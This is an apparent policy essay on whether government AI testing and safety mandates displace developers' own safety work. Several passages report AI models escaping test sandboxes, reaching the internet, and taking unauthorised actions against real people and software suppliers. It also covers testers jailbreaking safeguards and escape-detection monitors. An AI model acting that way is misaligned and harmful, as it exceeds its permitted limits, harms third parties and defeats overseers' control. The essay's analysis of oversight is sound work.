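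These findings suggest that the institutes' tests overlapped only partly with the companies' own. OpenAI said outside experts help it spot problems it might otherwise miss. However, the companies had an interest in praising governments whose goodwill they depend on. NIST (CAISI's parent body) and AISI both referred readers to the companies' posts, so their statements do not independently confirm the improvements. The testers also saw internal documents and live data that real attackers lack, so some of the faults they found would have been hard for anyone else to exploit.

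The government tests required much work from the developers. OpenAI built special versions of its systems for AISI, switched off selected protections so that testers could examine the parts separately, and held meetings about once a week. Anthropic supplied documentation and live scores from its filters, and its staff were in touch with the testers every day in critical periods. OpenAI also began to measure its monitoring system against a set of attacks that AISI had discovered. These are examples of crowding in, though the people who supported the institutes may have had to put off other safety work.

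Safeguards improved over the period. According to DSIT's December 2025 *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours for a later generation of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some method. Such an improvement would be unlikely if developers were relying on AISI to do their work for them, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from AISI's reports and how much from the developers' own concern about misuse.

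Tests of GPT-6 Astra are the best recent sign that public and private testing turns up different things. OpenAI reported that, on a new set of alignment tests, Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In AISI's simulations, Astra did worse than Sol on one kind of behaviour, attacking software suppliers without being asked to. Both results can be right, because the tests put the model in different situations.

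No public document appears to show a developer dropping an in-house test because an institute runs it. Companies have continued to publish safety work alongside government testing. AISI tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI still ran new rounds of automated attacks with its own tools. Irregular, a private company, also tested the model, as its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes. Google issued a 217-page safety and security report with Gemini 4 Argon, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. AISI tests that model too.

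This is weaker evidence against displacement than it looks, because a company is unlikely to announce that it has left a test to the government, and in-house testing may have grown less than it would have without the institutes. A useful record would list each in-house test, its start and end dates, and whether an institute covered the same risk at the time.

### The interruptions of 2026

In 2026 outside testers lost access to some models, which gives a rough way to check whether developers had come to depend on those testers. If an institute's tests displace private ones, private testing should rise when the institute's tests stop.

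The earliest interruption came from Anthropic itself, which stopped all its cyber evaluations (tests of whether a model can break into computer systems) on 23 July after it found signs that Claude had reached the internet. It soon restarted its internal tests, and by 31 August it had also allowed outside organisations to resume. This episode is almost useless as a test of displacement because Anthropic halted its own tests and its contractors' tests together, so for a time nobody's testing could fill the gap.

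Anthropic's safety effort rose during the pause, but it went into security. Its engineers built software that detects and stops a model trying to escape from a test, searched the records of recent tests for earlier escapes, and moved the riskiest tests to better-protected systems. The company also asked outside testers to take three steps that make their testing safer but more expensive: verify before every evaluation that the test system is sealed, let the model try to escape under close supervision, and monitor each run as it happens.

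AISI needed such precautions too. In 10 of 122 runs during AISI's testing in July, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Most of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI has since changed the security of its evaluations. A government test can therefore cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent, which the simple model leaves out.

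The next interruption affected only the British institute. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the first time it had released a model without giving AISI access beforehand. It did give access to similar American organisations, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Neither company answered ITPro's request for confirmation.

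In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that the announcement didn't name all the models, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. So it is unclear which models British testers lost access to, and for how long.

These limits are a better test of crowding out than Anthropic's pause, because the developers could still run their own evaluations. No document shows that in-house or privately contracted testing grew to fill the gap. Anthropic did add evaluations in this period. It wrote that its checks before release had given no warning of how badly its models could behave, and that the new evaluations were aimed at that behaviour. It gave the summer's incidents as the reason for adding them, not the absence of British testers.

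The lack of a visible response is not strong evidence against displacement either. American government testers were still working, so developers had lost only part of the public testing. The gap lasted weeks, and a company needs longer than that to hire people and build new tests. Developers might also not replace public testing that they lose, as the energy executives' answers about research money suggested.

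It would be more informative to compare the safety documents for Mythos 5, which AISI tested, with those for Mythos 5.1, which it did not. If Anthropic had relied on AISI for some of its cyber capability tests, its own cyber tests should be broader for the later model. Broader tests would still be hard to interpret, because the July incidents also gave Anthropic a reason to test more.

### Evaluators inside the company

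In October 2026 Anthropic gave employee-level access to six researchers from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot block METR's publications and can ask it to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks each removal is justified. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement.

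Anthropic compared this to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in the largest banks. Other outside evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

METR, which is not a government body, raises the same question of displacement because someone other than the developer pays for most of the work. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, though they give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

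An embedded evaluator sees the same documents as the in-house team, so the two are likely to find many of the same problems. In the model, this high overlap reduces the value of in-house work most when K is zero. But METR can publish what it finds, so K is probably well above zero. The right to publish may therefore determine whether embedding weakens or strengthens a company's own risk assessment. A company that wanted to save money on risk assessment would prefer an evaluator who reported only to its managers.

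In a separate project, METR made an outside assessment of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. It worked from 12 August to 29 October, using internal data and interviews with staff, and published the results on 5 November. METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of test results, the figure was 1.9 times. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models.

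METR's work did not replace Anthropic's own analysis, which co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's work also put pressure on Anthropic's assessment. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A developer that expects an outsider to apply its safety policy in public has a reason to apply it carefully beforehand.

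The November review was less independent than the embedded arrangement is meant to be. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and took out most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details could have helped other developers move faster. Readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust, so the review puts less pressure on Anthropic than a full report would have.

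Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and that six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. METR is therefore unlikely to be able to replace Anthropic's risk team, but it could still displace some of Anthropic's own safety work. Managers and investors could take the presence of outside evaluators as proof that somebody has checked everything, and stop asking whether the company's own team is large enough. Publishing the size of both teams each year would make any displacement easier to notice.

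## Mandatory minimums and effort above the minimum

Suppose three developers spend 2, 5 and 9 units on safety, and a new law requires each of them to spend at least 5. The lowest spender moves up to 5, so the total rises from 16 to 19. But if the highest spender decides that the legal minimum is enough and drops from 9 to 5, the total is 15, less than before the law.

The leader can cut a little without undoing the benefit. The lowest spender adds 3 units, so the total still rises if the leader cuts fewer than 3. The level of the minimum matters too:

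| Legal minimum | Total if nobody cuts | Total if everyone ends up at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – |
| 4 | 18 | 12 |
| 5 | 19 | 15 |
| 6 | 21 | 18 |
| 8 | 25 | 24 |

If everyone ends up at the minimum, total effort rises only when the minimum is higher than the old average, which is 5.33 here. A low minimum therefore offers the smallest possible gain in total effort and risks the largest loss. Low minimums are also the easiest to pass into law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, lost some of its safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

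Total spending is only a rough guide to risk. If the main danger comes from the least careful developer, raising its spending from 2 to 5 units may reduce risk more than the leader's 4-unit cut increases it. But if the leader also trains the most capable models, its cut may matter more.

### Why a leader might drop to the minimum

A careful developer may spend more on safety than its rivals partly to gain a reputation for care. Suppose that being known as the most careful developer is worth 8, and that each extra unit of safety work costs a less careful rival 2. A rival at 5 won't match a leader at 9, because the four extra units would cost it 8, as much as the reputation is worth. Suppose the law then sets a minimum of 5, and customers start treating every developer that complies as careful. If this reduces the reputation's value to 4, the leader needs a lead of only 2 units to keep it,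 so it drops to 7. The minimum also raises a third developer from 2 to 5, so total effort rises from 16 to 17. The total would fall below 16 only if the law removed more than three-quarters of the reputation's original value.

A minimum can also lead the company that spends the most on safety to spend more. If the law requires 7 units of spending and the leader's reputation is still worth 8, the leader must spend 11 to stay four units ahead. So the effect depends on whether customers, recruits and investors still care about differences between companies that all obey the law.

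Amodei thinks such differences matter a great deal. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. His company benefits from this story, and Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may name a practice to fit in. If the story is true, Anthropic would lose a recruiting advantage if a law made the practice universal. It could then look for a new practice to be known for, or save its money.

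Companies also exceed the law to keep a stricter law from passing. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled consumers who must pay to organise before they can win regulation. In the model, companies restrain themselves just enough to make organising not worth the cost. The economists tested this on American releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases more where the threat was greater.

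For example, suppose a law would cost a developer 20 units of money, and extra safety work costing 4 units would lower the chance of that law from 50% to 20%. The work saves 6 units on average, so it is worth doing. Once the law has passed, the same work saves nothing. Clark and Hadfield (2020) observed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that many self-regulatory efforts are attempts "to ward off direct government regulation". Clark worked at OpenAI then and later co-founded Anthropic.

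Passing one law doesn't end this motive if a stricter one could follow. In the United States, that threat is probably growing. Federal legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders want a bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). A developer that dropped to California's minimum now would give those leaders an argument for a stricter minimum. But the motive would weaken if Congress passed a modest law that stopped states from going further.

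### When compliance protects a company in court

The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to do more than regulators require. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), liability creates a direct financial incentive to find risks and build protections before release. If obeying a safety rule also protects a company from lawsuits, it loses this incentive once it meets the legal minimum.

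Suppose an accident would cause harm costing 1,000, and a developer that meets the minimum has a 2% chance of causing one. Further work costing 6 would reduce the chance to 1%. A developer that has to pay for the harm would save 10 on average, so it would do the further work. If compliance were a complete defence to liability, the developer would save nothing and stop at the minimum. If courts accepted the defence half the time, it would save 5 and still stop there. If they accepted it a third of the time, it would save 6.7 and do the further work.

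Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, explained that a regulator who cannot see how dangerous each company is has to set one standard for all of them, and that standard will be too low for the most dangerous. The threat of a lawsuit makes those companies do more than the standard requires. In a companion article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell warned that nobody would exceed the rules if compliance protected companies from liability.

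Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) concluded in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that companies may take too little care when they are unsure how much a court will demand. A regulatory minimum corrects this, and it should be lower when companies also face liability than when it is used alone. A low legal minimum is therefore less worrying if companies can still be sued for taking too little care.

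Liability is a weak motive when the harm is larger than the company. If the developer in the example owned only 400, it could lose no more than 400. The extra work would then save it only 4, so it would not do the work even without a shield, and a shield would displace nothing. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists this among the problems that weaken liability, and argues that market pressure also does least to prevent catastrophic accidents whose victims are not customers. A liability shield therefore probably displaces more work on ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, than on catastrophes.

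The first version of California's SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI models and made certification a complete defence against claims for injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) objected that immunity "disincentivizes careful planning" and noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. A later version replaced the defence with a presumption, which claimants could disprove, that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

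Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of California's framework for verifying independent AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Under the law, a company's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The meaning of that phrase will be unclear until a court applies it, but a company that stops at the audit could still lose in court, which gives a careful company a reason to do more. Because the law doesn't require audits, it affects safety effort mainly by offering partial protection to companies that get them.

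According to Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability*, an injured person in the European Union can more easily prove that a product was defective if the company broke mandatory safety rules, including those in the AI Act. This gives companies a strong reason to meet the minimum. The rewards for exceeding it are less certain because the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* argues that the remaining law leaves small businesses and citizens with most of the risk.

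### When a rule replaces a sense of duty

People sometimes do less of the right thing once a rule fines them for not doing it. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested this in *A Fine Is a Price*, a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began to fine parents 10 shekels per child for arriving more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled in those centres and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, but the fine led them to see lateness as a service they could buy.

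An AI safety team might change in a similar way, with staff checking whether the paperwork is complete instead of whether the model is safe. But the study is weak evidence about companies, because the parents paid only a small fine for each late arrival, whereas a safety law may carry large penalties, and a company's budget depends on more than its employees' feelings. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested another explanation, that parents learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them. Developers could learn the same from a weak law without any change in their sense of duty.

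### India's 2% rule

The closest measurement of companies reducing their effort to a legal minimum comes from India. The Companies Act of 2013 required large companies to spend at least 2% of their average net profit over the previous three years on social causes such as education and health. From April 2014, it covered any company with net worth of 5 billion rupees, turnover of 10 billion or net profit of 50 million. Companies that spent less had to explain why, but at first they faced no penalty for the shortfall itself.

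*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018) compares companies above and below these thresholds, before and after the law. The law raised social spending among the companies it covered. Companies that had been spending less than 2% increased their spending, but large companies that had been spending more than 2% reduced theirs. This is the same pattern as in the example of the three developers.

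Some of the fall in spending among the highest spenders could have happened without the law. A company that builds a hospital may spend 4% of its profit in one year and 1% in the next, so companies chosen for high spending in one year will tend to spend less later. Companies also had no common definition of which spending counted until the law set one, so some of the earlier spending may have been of a different kind.

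Even if the whole effect is real, it may not carry over to AI. Social spending under India's 2% rule had to fall outside a company's ordinary business, so it brought mainly reputation and goodwill, and the rule set a figure against which that spending could be judged. Much AI safety work protects the developer's own product, and no law sets a required level of spending on it. The Indian result is therefore most relevant to work that a developer does largely for its reputation, such as voluntary reports and grants to outside researchers.

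Short and Toffel (2010) give some reason for optimism about enforcement in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*. They followed American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had promised the regulator to look for their own violations. Those that had promised were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

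The Indian study measured spending above a minimum, while Short and Toffel measured whether companies kept promises to obey the law. Their result suggests that inspectors can make a developer more likely to keep its safety commitments, but it doesn't show that the developer would go beyond what the inspectors check.

### The laws in force at the end of 2026

American state laws mostly regulate what developers disclose. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires certain developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500m in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but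 gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Anthropic backed both laws and SB 315, an Illinois bill that The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* also describes as a transparency measure.

SB 53 requires each large developer to write its own framework, and the state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its framework. The law sets no minimum amount of testing, so a developer that plans to spend 9 units on testing but might manage only 7 in a difficult year has a reason to promise 7. The law makes developers more likely to keep their promises, but may also lead them to promise less.

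Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its own Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Mowshowitz complains that this means one submission for the law and another "for real". But separate documents let a company keep a more ambitious policy without risking a fine each time it falls short. The ambitious policy is then voluntary, though, and easier to weaken, as some developers have since done with their commitments.

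The EU AI Act goes further than the state laws. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to fine developers from August 2026. A company can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

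The code asks signatories for "state-of-the-art" safety work, so the minimum can rise as the best companies improve. That makes it harder for the industry to settle at a low level of safety effort. A developer that invents an expensive new test may oblige its rivals to adopt it, which would preserve its advantage if the test costs them more. But the developer may also have to keep running the test indefinitely, which discourages it from inventing one, a problem economists call the ratchet effect. SB 53 has a weaker version of the state-of-the-art requirement, since developers must explain how they use industry best practice but don't have to match it.

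California may also raise its own minimum. Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing independent auditors inside leading AI companies and on a government-verified "kill switch" for their models. An earlier version of SB 813 defined audits to include assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks of legal compliance, according to the California Assembly's *SB 813*. Such assessments could have helped companies that do more than the law requires by restoring some of the reputation that a leader loses when everyone complies. The definition in the signed laws covers only controls needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

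The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, has no legal force. Its signatories agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Because the Accord carries no penalties, it cannot force a careless signatory to meet its standard, but a more careful signatory could cite that standard to justify doing less. All six could also use the Accord to argue that a law is unnecessary.

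### Why developers ask for mandates

Several developers have asked for mandates, which they would not do if mandates simply added costs. Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law with five parts: risk assessments before training, internal use and release; mandatory tests; outside evaluators inside every leading company; a waiting period before a new model can help build its successors; and government power to block models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. On the day California's auditing laws were signed, OpenAI backed both and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, Xinhua reported.

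A mandate can raise the effort of companies below the minimum, and also that of a leading developer that was holding back because of competition. A developer that waits 60 days before using a new model in its research gives up 60 days of its lead unless its rivals have to wait too.

Anthropic's plans fit this account. Amodei wants the law to set a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic intends to try only 14 days on its own, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The gap may reflect how much care competition prevents. It could also reflect how easy it is to recommend a longer wait when Congress is unlikely to require one soon.

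Anthropic still does some things that no law requires. It delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The article also reports that Anthropic said no particular incident had prompted the delay. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety work and more than 100 others will follow. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, but investors do not seem to have reacted badly to the delay.

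Developers may also want a law to bind their own future conduct. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, Amodei argued in 2025 that companies' incentive to disclose their safety work might change as their models became more powerful, so a law might be needed to keep them disclosing it. He now argues that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. He also wants any federal law to let states go further, and he says complying with it should not protect companies from liability. Those two conditions would preserve much of the motive to exceed the minimum.

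The industry's position is less consistent than these statements suggest. In late September, executives of the leading companies went to the White House and endorsed an approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. A company can support strict rules in principle and still hope that a voluntary accord will delay them.

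### The objection that rules protect large companies

Critics suspect that large developers ask for rules because rules hurt smaller rivals more. A safety duty that cost every company $10m a year would take 2% of revenue from a company that earns $500m but only 0.02% from one that earns $50bn. The large company could support the duty, pay for it easily and win customers from rivals that could not. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He accepts that many of them sincerely worry about safety, but notes that cheaper open models, which anyone can download and run, threaten their business.

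Exempting small companies answers much of this. SB 53 does so with a revenue threshold. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn over $500m from AI or spend over $1bn a year on AI research, The Decoder reported. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, objects that today's leading models use about 100 times as much computing as the proposal's threshold. This would be a serious objection to a rule based on computing alone. The proposal's revenue and spending test answers it, though a final bill might not include one. Amodei replies that the rules Anthropic supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies".

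Not all large companies want stricter rules. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws because they would add to a patchwork of standards, and industry lobbying had already weakened SB 53. If rules mainly protected incumbents, more incumbents would ask for strict ones. The more plausible worry is that a few leading developers will support rules close to what they already do. These rules would cost them little but burden their nearest competitors, and the leading developers could describe their existing practice as full compliance.

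## How rules and subsidies shift effort between firms

A rule that binds one company can change how much safety work another company does. Many AI products come from companies that build on a developer's model, such as a travel agency that turns it into a chatbot for customers. The developer does some safety work on the general model, and the downstream company does additional work when adapting it. Either might do less if the law makes the other do more. Developers also compete with one another, so a subsidy to one affects its rivals.

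Several formal models describe how rules and subsidies shift safety effort between firms. Unlike the standard public-good model, they include companies that buy from each other or compete. None includes a government that does safety work itself, and none uses data on what developers spend on safety, so their results depend on their assumptions.

### A standard for downstream companies only

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer and a downstream company that earn revenue from one product. The government first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies, which then agree how to split the revenue. The developer chooses how safe to make the AI model, and the downstream company either makes it safer or walks away, in which case neither earns anything. Revenue rises with the safety of the finished product,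 and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

Suppose two companies add safety to a shared product. Each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, which the companies split equally, and adding an amount e of safety costs a company e². Each company then maximizes its profit by adding 0.25 units, which brings the product's safety to 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and pays 0.0625 in costs, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

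Now suppose the law requires the downstream company's product to reach 0.49. The product is already at 0.50, but the law changes what happens if the developer does less. Without the law, the downstream company adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so a cut by the developer makes the product less safe and reduces revenue. With the law, the downstream company has to make up any shortfall below 0.49 or give up the product. The developer can therefore do no safety work at all. The downstream company then adds the whole 0.49 at a cost of 0.240, which its revenue of 0.245 just covers. The developer loses 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

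In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the developer to stop its safety work, and the product's safety falls to the level of the standard. Within that range, a weaker standard does more damage, and one just above 0.375 reduces safety by a quarter. A standard below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved by stopping its safety work.

A standard above 0.5 makes the product safer but can still displace the developer's effort. At 0.6, the downstream company would quit if it had to do all the work, so the developer adds about 0.05, just enough to prevent that. The developer's effort stays below its original 0.25 until the standard reaches about 0.93.

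Laufer and colleagues proved that, with these quadratic costs, every fixed revenue split that gives both companies a share has some weak standard that backfires. In their worked example, the companies learn about the law and then choose the split that maximises their joint profit, which raises the developer's share from 50% to about 88%. With that share, the developer would have added 0.44 without a standard, but it adds only 0.245 under a standard of 0.49.

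Weak standards also backfired in some of almost 50,000 numerical examples in which companies choose both safety and performance. In examples that varied how much work on one goal raised the cost of the other, and set a standard only for the downstream company, the developer worked only on performance. So in this model, the effort that a badly placed rule frees can go into making the product more capable.

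A standard for the developer works better. If the law requires the developer to reach 0.35, the downstream company still adds its 0.25, and the product reaches 0.60. Standards for both companies can work better still. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, each company adds 0.5. Safety doubles, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

Both companies gain because each normally receives only half the revenue from its own safety work and so does too little of it. They could promise each other to do more, but the downstream company moves last and would have a reason to break its promise. The law makes the promise credible, so a company might ask for a mandate for this reason as well as to bind its competitors.

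### When downstream companies make up the difference

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reached nearly opposite conclusions with a model of one developer and several competing downstream companies. The developer chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each company over the fee for using its AI model. Each company then decides how much safety work to add before competing for customers. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice, cost the downstream companies money through lost reputation or penalties. Both the developer and the downstream companies can reduce accidents by collecting more data for safety training.

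Write n for the developer's safety data and k for the data that one downstream company collects. The developer's data helps every company but suits each one's product less well, so it is worth only n^ρ to a company, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Each company then chooses

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ).

k_m is the total amount of protection at which another unit of data would cost the company more than it saved in accidents. It is higher when accidents are more expensive or the market is larger, and lower when data costs more. The company adds to whatever protection the developer supplies until the total reaches k_m. If the developer alone supplies more than k_m, the company adds nothing.

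The table applies Tsoy's formulas to an example in which k_m is 100, the developer's work is worth 50 to each company, ρ is 0.5, and doubling total protection halves the cost of accidents.

| Policy | Developer's contribution | Each company's own work | Total protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Audit requires 80 from the developer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Audit requires 120 from the developer | 120 | 0 | 120 |
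| Rule requires a total of 90 from each company | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Rule requires a total of 130 from each company | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| Subsidy pays half the developer's costs | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Subsidy pays half the companies' costs | 25 | 116 | 141 |

If an audit makes the developer contribute 30 more units of safety effort, each downstream company contributes 30 fewer. Products become no safer until the companies have stopped contributing altogether, after which a stricter audit does make them safer. A moderate audit can still be worthwhile because the developer does once what each company would otherwise do separately, which can raise the industry's total profit.

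A rule on the downstream companies does not reduce the developer's effort. If the rule requires less than the companies already achieve, nothing changes. If it requires more, they do more, and the developer does at least as much as before.

Subsidies follow the same pattern. Paying half the developer's costs doubles the value of its contribution but leaves total protection at 100, because the companies stop their own work. Paying half the companies' costs raises total protection, though the developer does less. When safety work becomes cheaper for the companies, the developer's work saves them less money, so they will pay less for it.

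### Why the two models disagree

The models give different answers for almost every rule:

| Rule | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must do more | Safety rises by the full amount | Downstream companies offset it until they stop |
| Downstream product must meet a standard below its current level | Safety can fall | No effect |
| Downstream product must meet a standard above its current level | Safety rises, but the developer may do less | Safety rises, and the developer does no less |

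Tsoy says the difference arises because Laufer and colleagues use a simple quadratic cost and don't directly model competition between downstream companies or the bargaining process. The companies in their model do bargain over revenue, though, and two other differences seem to explain more.

One difference between the models is what a downstream company does when no rule applies. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, each extra unit of safety brings in the same revenue, so the company adds the same amount whatever the developer has done. In Tsoy's, extra protection brings smaller and smaller savings, so the company adds only enough to reach a target. An audit of the developer therefore adds to safety in the first model but displaces downstream work in the second. A weak rule on downstream companies is also harmless in Tsoy's model because they would make up for a careless developer anyway,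 so the rule gives the developer no new opportunity to rely on them.

The other difference is when the companies agree on the price. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the companies fix the revenue split before the developer does its safety work. If the developer then leaves most of the work to its partner, the partner can't ask for a larger share. In Tsoy's model, the companies settle the fee after the developer has invested. If the developer did less, its customers would have to spend more on safety and would insist on a lower fee. A strict rule on the customers doesn't weaken the developer's motive to invest in safety, since its work still saves them money.

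Both arrangements probably exist in AI. A company that buys access month by month can look at a new model before deciding what to pay, which resembles Tsoy's order of events. A long contract that shares revenue from models the developer has yet to train is closer to Laufer and colleagues' version. Their backfiring result therefore applies better to exclusive partnerships than to ordinary sales of model access.

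Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors, such as offensive replies and unqualified advice, but excludes catastrophes, so the offset may not extend to them. A travel agency loses customers if its chatbot misleads them about refunds, which gives it a reason to add to the developer's safety work. It would lose far fewer if the same underlying AI model helped a stranger make a weapon. If the formula applied to that risk, k_m would be close to zero. The agency would have almost no safety work to cut, so nearly all the safety work that an audit required of the developer would be a net addition. The formula may not apply, however, because it assumes that risk falls smoothly as a company collects more data.

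Tsoy also considers making the developer liable for accidents. If the law only divides existing liability between the developer and its customers, neither changes its safety effort, because the developer passes its share on through higher fees. New liability could raise or lower safety effort, because it makes safety work more valuable but the whole business less profitable.

### Cheaper computing in a race

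When developers compete to build the most capable model, money meant for safety can end up improving performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied the effects of a government or supplier making computing power cheaper. In their model, developers simultaneously choose how much computing power to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. The better a developer performs relative to its rivals, the more likely it is to win a prize of fixed size. More safety work lowers the chance of a disaster, which would destroy the prize and also harm every developer.

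For identical developers, cheaper computing makes disaster less likely only if

θ < α/β.

Using 1% more computing for safety raises a model's safety, meaning the odds of avoiding a disaster, by α%. Using 1% more computing for performance raises performance by β%. More capable models are harder to make safe, so each 1% gain in performance reduces safety by θ%. If a developer buys 1% more computing for both purposes, safety rises by α% from the added safety computing but falls by θβ% because the model is more capable.

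Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a subsidy leads a developer to double its computing for both purposes. Before the subsidy, its odds of avoiding a disaster are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If θ is 0.5, the probability rises to about 83%. If θ is 1.5, it falls to about 77% despite the doubled safety effort. In that case, an offset rate measured in spending would show strong crowding in even though a disaster had become more likely.

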